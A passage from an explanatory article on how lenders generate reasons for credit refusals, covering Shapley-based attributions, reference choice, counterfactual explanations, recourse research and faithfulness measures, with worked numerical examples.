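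The method usually works in log-odds instead of probabilities. If p is the estimated probability of default, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 25% to about −1.1. Higher log-odds mean more risk, unlike Joan's points, which fall as risk rises. Nair and colleagues prefer this scale because developers generally fit credit models on it, so the inputs tend to have simpler effects on log-odds than on probabilities.

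To demonstrate the method, they simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs modelled on credit bureau data. They trained a neural network and constrained it so that, for example, more late payments could never reduce the estimated risk. The imaginary bank refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. The reference profile was a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input, and the model estimated its default probability at 1.6%.

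The model gave one refused applicant a probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, that is −0.876, compared with −4.117 for the reference, and the method divided the difference of 3.241 among the inputs. The largest share, 1.928, went to the age of the applicant's credit history. Inquiries in the past 12 months received 1.010, card inquiries in the past 24 months 0.186 and average card balance 0.112. The measures of late payment received exactly zero because neither the applicant nor the reference had paid late.

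Several of the ten inputs measured nearly the same thing, so the researchers combined them into five groups and repeated the calculation, moving all the inputs in a group from the reference's values to the applicant's together. Credit age then accounted for 59% of the difference and inquiries for 36%, so these became the two reasons. Finally, the bank would look up the reason code for each, such as "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", a phrase from Regulation B's sample forms as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

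The demonstration also shows a weakness in using an excellent customer as the reference. The cutoff of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and this applicant missed it by only 0.22. That shortfall is 7% of the difference that the method divided up, and the other 93% is the gap between a customer at the cutoff and an excellent one. The three inquiries in the past year contributed about 1.0, and their effect in this model was roughly linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval. Yet the method ranked credit age well ahead of inquiries, because it compared the applicant with an excellent customer rather than with one at the cutoff.

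### Four problems and a two-line letter

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to test how averaging over orders affects the reasons. An applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency (a seriously late payment) and several recent inquiries. The short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The applicant's log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than those of a reference with none of these problems.

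The four factors can arrive in 24 orders. The delinquency adds 3 in every order, so its Shapley value is 3. Inquiries always add 2.5, so their value is 2.5. The short history adds 4 if high utilisation has already arrived, and nothing otherwise. Utilisation arrives before it in 12 of the 24 orders, so the short history adds an average of 12 × 4 / 24, or 2. The same calculation gives a value of 2 for utilisation.

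The formula gives the same result. Four sets contain utilisation but not credit history: utilisation alone, utilisation with the delinquency, utilisation with the inquiries, and utilisation with both. Their weights are 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24, which add up to one half, and half of 4 is 2.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
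| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9.5 | |

A letter with two reasons would cite the delinquency and the inquiries. If the applicant missed the cutoff by 3.5 in log-odds, removing either cited problem alone would not be enough, but correcting the utilisation, which the letter leaves out, would lower the log-odds by 4 and get the loan approved. If the utilisation figure was a credit bureau's mistake, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

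Ranking by the right-hand column instead can miss a penalty that more than one factor triggers. Suppose the model adds the 4 whenever *either* the history is short or the utilisation is high. An applicant with both problems who fixed only one would still incur the full penalty, so the right-hand column would show 0 for each, and the bank would leave out the largest penalty in the file. The Shapley value would still be 2 for each factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the effect of changing one factor can't simply replace the Shapley ranking.

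A letter giving four reasons would cover every factor in this example. But many credit models have far more than four factors that can count against an applicant, so the lender still has to leave some out.

### TreeSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley needs 2ⁿ runs of the model for n inputs. Nair and colleagues treat the roughly one million runs needed for 20 inputs as manageable, but the calculation is impossible for several hundred. Lenders whose models have that many inputs therefore either group them first or use a faster method.

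SHAP is a family of methods that usually fill the empty fields with values from many customers' records and average the results. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the possible combinations and uses regression to estimate the shares. TreeSHAP works only on tree models and is much faster, because it follows the branches of each tree instead of trying every combination.

The two versions of TreeSHAP calculate different things. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American card company Discover, compares them with the two standard definitions of a SHAP value. The marginal definition fills an empty field from customers in general, while the conditional definition fills it only from customers who resemble the applicant on the fields already filled. The "interventional" version computes the marginal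 value for a given sample of customers. The other version's value depends on how the trees happen to be built and matches neither definition.

The choice of definition can affect whether a reason in a refusal letter is lawful. Suppose that a model doesn't use inquiries, but people with many inquiries also tend to pay late. Under the conditional definition, inquiries can still get a nonzero value because they help predict an input that the model does use. US law lets a lender cite only factors that its system scored, so citing inquiries would be unlawful. Under the marginal definition, an input that the model doesn't use always gets zero. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues chose marginal values because regulation of the industry concerns how a particular model's predictions depend on its inputs.

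Interventional TreeSHAP gives the baseline Shapley values if the sample of customers is a single reference. If the sample is a group of applicants who narrowly passed, it averages the baseline Shapley values obtained by using each of them as the reference. A lender with a boosted tree model can therefore get baseline Shapley values for individual inputs without running the model a million times.

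Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks. It changes all the inputs together in tiny steps, along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, and adds up how much of the change in score comes from each input. These shares also add up to the full difference in score, but they can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a score contains the term 6ab², and both a and b are 0 for the reference and 1 for the applicant. Whichever input changes last adds the whole 6, so baseline Shapley gives each input 3. Integrated gradients gives 2 to a and 4 to b. The method needs a score that changes smoothly, so it doesn't work on boosted trees, whose scores move in jumps.

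LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around the applicant's own record, without using a reference. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME won't work for refusals when the applicant and the approved reference are far apart, because a straight line that fits near the applicant may be wrong for most of the distance between them.

Zest AI stresses that its Shapley-based methods, unlike LIME, don't approximate the model. This is true of the arithmetic if the software computes the values in full. But the results still depend on a rule and a reference that somebody chose, and a different choice would give equally exact figures and possibly different reasons.

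### Two comparison groups, two leading reasons

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They consider a very good profile, the passing profile that the applicant could reach with the smallest change, and the one that would take the smallest change in only those inputs that customers can more easily alter. They caution that the line between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a reference that varies from person to person may be hard to explain to all customers.

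Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, since the letter is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant when it could have approved them. This seems right, and it would have helped the applicant who missed by 0.22. But applicants can pass narrowly in many ways, so the argument doesn't settle which one near the cutoff to use as the reference.

The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov shows how much the stated reasons depend on which approved applicants are used for comparison. They set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, then compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log-odds. They chose the 50 in two ways, at random and by taking those who most often ended up in the same final branches of the model's trees as the applicant.

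The earlier applicant, whose leading reason changed with the reference, had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit on cards and other revolving credit. The table shows both comparisons in full, with contributions in log-odds.

| | 50 at random | 50 most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with an account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
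| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other three groups of inputs together | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so the difference had to come from late payments rather than utilisation. Delinquency contributed more than the total difference because the applicant did better than the group in other ways. Everyone in the similar group also had a late payment, so delinquency explained less of the difference, and the group's much lower utilisation explained most of the rest. A two-reason letter would cite delinquency and file age if it were based on the random group, but revolving credit and delinquency if it were based on the similar group.

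Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Across all the refusals they analysed, though, switching reference groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, while keeping the references the same, changed the leading reason for about 7%. Rebuilding the model with other boosting software changed it for 3% to 6%. The simulated data had six groups of inputs, and the percentages may not carry over to a real lender, but they suggest that a bank should test its choice of reference at least as carefully as its choice of software.

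The random group is closer to the commentary's first example, which uses the average of everyone at or just above the cutoff. With matching on similarity, whatever the applicant shares with the reference can't appear as a reason. Someone refused mainly over a serious delinquency could be compared only with people who had one too, and then be told that the problem was card debt. But people who passed despite a similar delinquency may be a more realistic model for that applicant than people who never missed a payment. The bank should at least settle the rule for choosing the group before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever group gives the more convenient reasons.

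### Near-duplicate inputs and impossible records

Credit models often include several measures of the same problem, which can distort a ranking of reasons. Suppose a model has ten measures of late payment, each with a Shapley value of 0.4, and one measure of inquiries with a value of 0.5. Inquiries would rank first, although the late payment measures together counted eight times as much against the applicant.

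The second refused applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration, with a default probability of 85.8%, shows the opposite problem. Before grouping, the four largest contributions came from accounts past due in the past year (1.850), the amount past due (1.712), credit age (1.565) and accounts past due in the past six months (0.984). In a letter listing these four reasons, three would have been about late payments. After grouping, late payments contributed 4.476 and credit age 1.785, and nothing else counted against the applicant.

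Grouping also changed the figures. The three late-payment values add up to 4.546, compared with 4.476 for the group, and the value for credit age rose by 0.22 even though credit age was not in the group. The figures change because the calculation adds all of a group's inputs at once, which excludes the orders in which credit age is added between two of them.

Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that a lender generally can't obtain a group's Shapley value by running TreeSHAP on the separate inputs and adding up the results. A lender that does this is using a different rule. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) sets out both approaches, along with a third in which the members of a group act together but still receive individual shares. In one version of the third, the Owen value, the members' shares add up to the group's value. A lender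 could use the group's value to rank the reasons and the members' shares to decide on the wording.

Which factors to group together is a matter of judgement. In the four-factor example, a bank that treated credit history and utilisation as one factor would give it a value of 4 and list it first in the letter. Hardly anyone would group those two, since a customer would see them as separate problems, but the calculation allows it.

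Mixed records can also describe customers who cannot exist. The applicant in the simulation owed $16,229 on a limit of $30,809, a utilisation of 53%. If balance, limit and utilisation were separate inputs, the method would test a record that combined the applicant's balance and limit with a reference customer's utilisation of 27%. The model's training data contained nothing like this record, so its score for the record may be meaningless, but that score would still affect the reasons.

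Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always replacing the three inputs together. They didn't check whether combinations of different groups made sense, but they measured how far the model was from the true risk on mixed records. The typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 in log-odds, about the same as for the refused applicants' unaltered records and small compared with the average difference of 1.48 that they were explaining. This is reassuring, but the simulation may make the method look better than it is, because it generated the groups separately, linked only by three underlying traits, so strange combinations were less likely than in real credit files.

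*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) proposes a method for boosted trees that avoids mixed records. Each tree gives every applicant one number, and an applicant's score is the sum of those numbers. The method compares the applicant with a real accepted applicant by subtracting their numbers tree by tree, and these differences add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. But a tree can use several inputs, so the lender still has to translate each tree's difference into a reason that a customer could read.

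### From a number to a phrase

After ranking the groups, the lender gives each one a reason code. In Zest AI's example, an applicant called Marie has the top reason "Recent Delinquencies", which covers three inputs: her delinquencies in the last 30, 60 and 90 days.

Such lists can be debatable. The codes for one of Zest AI's real models include both "Recent Inquiries" and "Inquiries". Three other codes, "Recent Delinquencies", "Amount Past Due" and "Collection Account Payment Past Due", all concern money not paid on time. A lender that merged them might rank its reasons differently.

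A broad group can also be hard to put into words. In the simulated case, "revolving credit" contributed 1.14, but that number doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Sudjianto and Burakov had to go back to the records, where the applicant's limit was close to the similar group's average but the balance was about twice that group's average, which suggested the problem was utilisation. A lender sending out thousands of letters would need software to make that judgement.

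A stated reason can also get the direction of an effect wrong. The same applicant's oldest account was 294 months old (more than 24 years), yet file age counted as adverse in the comparison with the random group. This happened because the researchers built a changing effect of file age into the simulation, and they don't claim that it is true of real borrowers. But if a real model had learned something similar and the bank's code was "credit history too short", the letter would be false. The neutral "length of credit history" would be accurate, but most people would still take it to mean "too short".

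Nair and colleagues would prevent this by constraining the model. They argue that wherever experts expect risk to move in one direction, the lender should force the model's score to move that way too, because otherwise its reasons won't make sense. A code with a fixed direction is then much safer to use.

Regulation B's sample checklist may have no suitable box for an unusual input, but it ends with "Other, specify", where the lender can write the real reason.

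### What lenders use in practice

Public evidence about this is thin. The best official source is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which contains the January 2025 findings mentioned earlier. The examiners told car lenders, which in some cases used models with more than a thousand inputs, to test their methods. The lenders then revised their procedures and submitted reports on their validation attempts, which the examiners were still reviewing. The bureau didn't name the methods. It also uses the plural even when a finding concerns a single firm, so the report doesn't show how common the problem was.

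Most of the other information comes from firms with a product to sell or a method to patent. Zest AI, which reports more than 600 active models, says it uses Shapley-based methods throughout, with integrated gradients for neural networks. It also says that lenders commonly group inputs into reason codes and now generate virtually all reasons by computer, even for simple models. Shanklin and colleagues report that Wells Fargo applied for a patent on the procedure that Nair and colleagues describe. The application doesn't show that the bank uses the procedure for its letters. Shanklin and colleagues also found several other firms' tools for generating notices, but there is less published detail about how these tools work.

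Shapley-based methods are therefore probably widespread among lenders with complex models, though no count confirms it. Even less is known about which references and groups those lenders use. A refused customer can't find out from the letter, because Regulation B doesn't require the lender to describe how it selected the reasons.

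## Do explanations help customers correct errors or improve their chances?

A refused customer can use an explanation to find a mistake in the bank's data, or to decide what to change before applying again. The evidence is better for finding mistakes. People are good at spotting a wrong fact when they can see the data. Showing customers how to get approved is harder, because the factors that counted most against them are often not the ones that would change the outcome.

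### How to compute a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations are the most direct attempt to tell customers what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines one as a statement that the model returned a certain score because some inputs had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a customer who earns £30,000 but would have approved the same customer on £45,000. The statement does not describe the model's internal workings, so a firm can produce one for any model it can run.

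Many such statements are true of any refusal, since a customer earning £10 million would presumably have got the loan too. Wachter and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the customer's record, x′ is an altered record, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record and y′ is the score the customer needs. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and λ sets its weight. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two records. It is the sum of the changes in the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between one person's value and the median. Dividing by the MAD puts changes in dollars and changes in years on a common scale.

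Suppose another applicant, Omar, has a lender that uses a simpler model than Joan's. It gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income and subtracts 4 for every $1,000 of card debt. Omar earns $30,000 and owes $10,000 on his cards, so he scores 60 − 40 = 20. The cutoff is 40. He could gain the missing 20 points by earning $10,000 more or owing $5,000 less.

Suppose the MAD is $8,000 for income and $3,000 for card debt. The change in income has a distance of 10/8, or 1.25, and the change in debt has a distance of 5/3, or about 1.67. Making half of each change gives a distance of about 1.46. The change in income has the smallest distance, so the lender writes, "If you had earned $40,000, we would have approved you."

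The software reaches this answer by raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is so light that the best answer is a rise of about $8,440, which gives a score of 36.9 and still fails. With λ at 1, the best answer is a rise of about $9,980, which gives a score of 39.97.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the suggested changes depend on the measure of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain squared distances, the search returned nonsensical values such as a race of −0.4 or a grade average of 8.4. The answers became readable after they scaled the inputs and restricted race to its two recorded values. For one black student, the network would have predicted an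 average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test. Nobody can act on an explanation that requires changing race, but it would be useful evidence for a student who suspected discrimination.

### Several true answers, and who picks one

Joan could have passed with no debt in collection or with lower card utilisation. She would also have passed, with 165 points, if her oldest account and recent inquiries had both earned full points, which requires only time.

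Each of these could go into a letter, and she would respond differently to each. After reading the first, she might check her credit record, where she would find another woman's phone bill. After the second, she would pay down her cards, and after the third, she would wait for years.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing tools produce a single family of explanations, which give sufficient reasons. For Joan, paying down her cards would be enough, but it isn't the only way to pass, and a letter that mentions only her cards could easily make her think it is. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving customers several counterfactuals.

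If the letter has room for only one change, the lender's choice of scale can determine which one it includes. Suppose a second lender uses the same model as Omar's, but its applicants have more similar incomes, with a MAD of $5,000. The change in income now has a distance of 2 and the change in debt still has a distance of 1.67, so the second lender tells Omar to reduce his debt, even though his finances and the model are the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this kind of scaling reflects the lender's data, not the customer's life. It matters to Omar whether raising his income by $10,000 is harder than paying off $5,000 of debt, but the lender doesn't know which is harder for him.

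A customer can qualify for a loan at 20% interest by making one change and at 9% by making another. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender decides which of these outcomes to explain, and it could choose the one that earns it the most. When the EU court remarked in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, it set no limit on this choice.

### What both kinds of explanation take for granted

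Barocas and colleagues direct most of their argument at both counterfactuals and principal reasons, which mention only a few inputs and can mislead the customer by leaving out the rest.

They give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. A refused applicant learns from the lender's letter that a higher income would have been enough. He finds a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses him again. If he had stayed and waited for a raise, he would have needed a smaller increase than the letter suggested, because his length of employment would have grown in the meantime. The letter was accurate about the model, but it held only if his income changed and everything else stayed the same, and he had no way of knowing that his length of employment mattered.

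Lenders also retrain their models, so a customer may spend a year making the recommended change and then face a different model. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues would have the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a customer who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would make the advice worth following, but a lender that had to honour last year's promises in a recession would probably make its letters much vaguer.

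The advice also assumes that moving in the right direction always helps. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would be allowed to learn that a lower income improves someone's chances. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found this pattern in a boosted tree model that they had trained on public data without constraints. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. Another was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. If told only "credit utilisation", this applicant could have paid off nearly half of the balance and still been refused, because 55% fell between two passing ranges, the 2nd of which began just above 50%. A lender can prevent this by constraining its model, as Nair and colleagues recommend.

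Tailoring the advice to the customer would solve some of these problems but create others. The lender would need to know about the customer's health, family and plans to judge whether a new job is a realistic suggestion, and few people would want to share that information. Suggesting many possible changes, or offering a tool that lets customers try them out, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and that a legal duty to act in the customer's interests is worth exploring.

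Their paper is an argument about what can go wrong. It doesn't measure how often it does.

### Changes that are within a customer's power

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made part of the problem measurable. They test whether a refused applicant has recourse under a fixed model by looking for the cheapest change within that person's power that would lead to approval:

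minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

An action, a, is a set of changes to the record x, and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as a lower age, the loss of a doctorate or a fractional number of credit cards. For linear models such as logistic regression, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists.

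The method can also list several options. One refused card customer in their data had made no recent payment. Either a payment of $790 or a payment of $515 combined with one more month at a zero balance would have been enough.

Even a simple, readable model can leave people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regression models on data from 30,000 card customers, each with a heavier penalty for using many inputs. The error rate barely changed, but under the heavier penalties some customers had no route to approval. Among those who still had one, the median customer had to move some input by at least 39 percentiles under the heaviest penalty, compared with 20 under the lightest. The cause was an input that recorded whether the customer had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would have restored recourse.

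The results depend heavily on which changes the analyst includes in A(x), the set of changes allowed for a customer. One published list of changes, for a 28-year-old, includes increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This matches how the model responded, and the researchers had allowed the number to move in either direction, but no lender could advise a customer to make a late payment.

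*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to prove, for any type of model, that no action by an applicant would change a refusal. The method lists every record the applicant could reach, called the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If the model refuses them all, the applicant has no recourse.

In their small example, a model uses two facts: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both can only change from no to yes. A person with two yeses therefore can't change either fact, so their reachable set contains only their current record. The most accurate model for this data refuses exactly that group of 42 people, although 15 of them would have repaid. In real lending, lenders also have trouble noticing such people, because someone who never gets a loan has no record of repaying it.

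On a public set of 5,842 home-equity credit applications, Kothari and colleagues found that a logistic regression model left 22.2% of the people it refused with no recourse. Existing software mostly failed to detect this. DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people refused by a boosted tree model and found no recourse for another 21.1% who did have it. The impossible advice broke rules that link inputs, such as that an account can't get three years older unless its owner does too. When the researchers enforced only simple rules on each input separately, another tool appeared to find recourse for about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression.

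### Reasons that lead nowhere

A tool like DiCE at least tries to find a route to approval. Most lenders' letters list the factors with the largest attributions instead, and Cheon and colleagues tested how often those factors would have been any use. They give each input a responsiveness score:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

The score for input j is the share of the possible changes to it, with their knock-on effects, that would lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would get the application approved, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

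They then trained models on three public lending datasets and used SHAP and LIME to produce four reasons for every refused applicant. The table shows how many refused applicants could have got approval by changing a single input, and how many of the letters listed at least one such input.

| Data and model | Applicants with a single-input route | SHAP letters naming one | LIME letters naming one |
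|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| Home-equity credit, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

In the first row, 77.3% of the SHAP letters were useless for this purpose, mostly because 59% of applicants had no single-input route that any list of reasons could have given them. Of the 41% who did have one, slightly more than half got a letter that mentioned it. SHAP did better on the Give Me Some Credit data and failed almost completely on the German data, where applicants could change only 9 of the 36 inputs. Removing the unchangeable inputs before ranking slightly raised the first SHAP figure,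 from 22.7% to 29.7%.

These percentages aren't reliable estimates for real lenders, because the public datasets have simplified inputs and a lender that used a reference close to its cutoff might get better results. The test is also strict. A letter that names two factors counts as a failure if the applicant would have to change both, as 36.8% of those refused by the first model would.

The share of refused applicants with no route to approval is also uncertain. Cheon and colleagues found 53.1% for a boosted tree model on the home-equity data, while Kothari and colleagues found 22.3% for the same type of model on the same data. Their figures for logistic regression are identical. The two teams presumably ended up with different boosted models. If so, a lender can't infer recourse from the type of model and has to test its own.

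What the results do establish is that an attribution and a route to approval are different things, as in the four-factor example.

Cheon and colleagues would rank reasons by responsiveness and send no explanation to people whose outcome can't change, since any list of reasons would mislead them. An American lender could not withhold the explanation, because it owes every refused applicant the principal reasons, but it could add the responsive inputs to the letter as advice.

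### Why similar customers may get different advice

Customers with nearly identical records might also reasonably expect a bank to give them similar advice on how to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, attribution-based explanations cannot always do this if they must also show customers how to change the decision.

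An attribution method is robust if a small change in the customer's record never causes a jump in the attribution. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever a customer has a successful change within reach, the attribution points towards one. The attribution doesn't have to identify the best change or show how large the change should be.

The theorem assumes that a customer can change their record by at most some fixed distance and cares only about the model's output before and after the change. Some starting output must be unsatisfactory, and another output must be good enough. The possible records must also include a straight line, longer than that distance, along which the customer is free to move. Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and recourse sensitive.

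An example with one input shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the score is x², and each customer wants to raise it by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Everyone at 0.25 or below can succeed by moving left, and everyone at −0.25 or above can succeed by moving right. Above 0.25 only a move to the right works, so the attribution there must be positive. Below −0.25 only a move to the left works, so it must be negative. If the attribution varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25, where it gives no direction to a customer who could succeed by moving either way.

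Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. When two equally small changes would each reverse the decision, such as clearing a debt or paying down a card, a tiny difference in the customer's record can change which one the search returns.

Some models avoid the problem the theorem describes. Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual is both robust and recourse sensitive if the set of approved records is convex, meaning that any record on the straight line between two approved ones would also be approved. Linear models have this property. A model that approves people for either of two different strengths generally doesn't, because someone halfway between two approved people may have neither strength.

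The practical damage seems limited. A letter that gives two reasons can already change abruptly when the customer's data change slightly, since a factor is either listed or not. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first when it conflicts with robustness, and one remedy they suggest is to give the customer the whole set of routes to a different decision instead of one. Wachter and colleagues also wanted this, for a different reason.

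### A British experiment on spotting errors

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with an explanation. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed each five invented credit applications, with the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

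Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm had used a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's details. In the second, it had used only debts in collection and left out an income of £180,000 and low card use. In the third, it had left out an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction, much as an attribution does. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the first group's result and, for each of the other groups, the difference from it in percentage points.

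| | Data only | Factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
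| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Nearly everyone caught the wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. But people who learned more about how the algorithm worked became worse at challenging a bad rule, though they felt more confident that they could. Belton and colleagues suggest that those who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. Results from the last two groups support this. The groups differed only in whether they were shown the rule, and showing it reduced the share who challenged the one-factor refusal from 71% to 59%.

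I would not lean too hard on the two middle rows of losses.

The researchers counted a refusal as wrong when it disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments, so a participant could reasonably have accepted a strict rule about debts in collection. The experiment used one example of each kind of error, and an income of £280,000 is not typical. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations is better than none.

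The participants were members of the public, but bank staff reviewing a decision with the rule on the screen might also check only that the software applied it. Laws that provide for human review rely on the reviewer to notice when a model has treated someone unreasonably.

### The case for reasons that nobody can act on

Researchers who study recourse consider a letter a failure if it doesn't show the customer a way to get approved. A letter can comply with US law without doing this, and Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that adverse action notices are also meant to expose discrimination and let customers correct mistakes.

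A factor can help customers correct mistakes even if they have no power to change it. Nobody can undo a past bankruptcy, so a search limited to actions the customer could take would never suggest removing one. But if the bankruptcy belongs to someone else, it is the most important thing the letter could mention. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they let their search change each input independently, since an error in one field of a record need not affect the rest. A lender could therefore run two searches, one for possible errors that would change the decision if corrected, and one for changes the customer could make.

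The British results suggest that the first search would be worthwhile if Joan could compare the recorded data with her true details, as participants could with the applicant's. An American letter that gives "collection action" as a reason doesn't include the amount or the creditor, so she would have to order her credit report to make that comparison.

Requiring firms to give reasons is also supposed to deter discrimination, but Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations could weaken this effect. A method that selects the easiest change for the customer to make will leave out race or age even if the decision largely depended on it, and the customer will believe they were refused because of something they could control.

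Cheon and colleagues reply that audits and less discriminatory models can deal with discrimination, so the letter could concentrate on recourse. But audits cover groups of customers and give an individual applicant nothing to base a complaint on. Neither paper measures how much the duty to give reasons deters lenders.

A letter could give the main reasons for refusal, with the recorded value behind each, and then say separately what would have led to approval. For some customers, the second part would have to say that the lender found no change that would have changed the decision, but they would at least know not to spend six months preparing to apply to the same model again.

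## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for the case explained. The letter that gave Joan's inquiries as the reason for refusing her fails this definition, but the definition doesn't give a bank a way to test a letter that is less obviously wrong.

Suppose a letter gives two reasons for refusing Joan a loan, the debt in collection and high card utilisation. She could naturally read it as saying that fixing either problem would have got her the loan, which is true. She could just as naturally read it as saying that the two problems were enough for a refusal whatever else was in her record. That is false, because even with both problems she would have been approved if her account age and inquiries had been the best possible.

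Researchers have written formulas to measure faithfulness, each based on one interpretation of the definition. The same explanation can therefore be faithful by one formula and unfaithful by another.

### Three measures and a disagreement

Let s(x) be the model's score for a record x, where a higher score means stronger support for the decision. For a refusal, a higher score means higher risk. The explanation is either an attribution φ, with one number per input, or a short list R of inputs.

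Infidelity, which comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the score:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a change to the record, drawn at random from a range that the tester chooses. The term φ · I multiplies each input's attribution by its change and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The rest of the bracket is the actual fall, so lower infidelity means a more accurate prediction.

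The other two measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, and they apply to a list:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If the listed inputs are enough to produce the decision, the score should stay high when only those inputs are kept, so a low sufficiency figure is good. If the decision depended on them, the score should fall when they are removed, so a high comprehensiveness figure is good. Removing an input means deleting words in a text or, in a credit record, filling the field from a reference, as for Shapley values.

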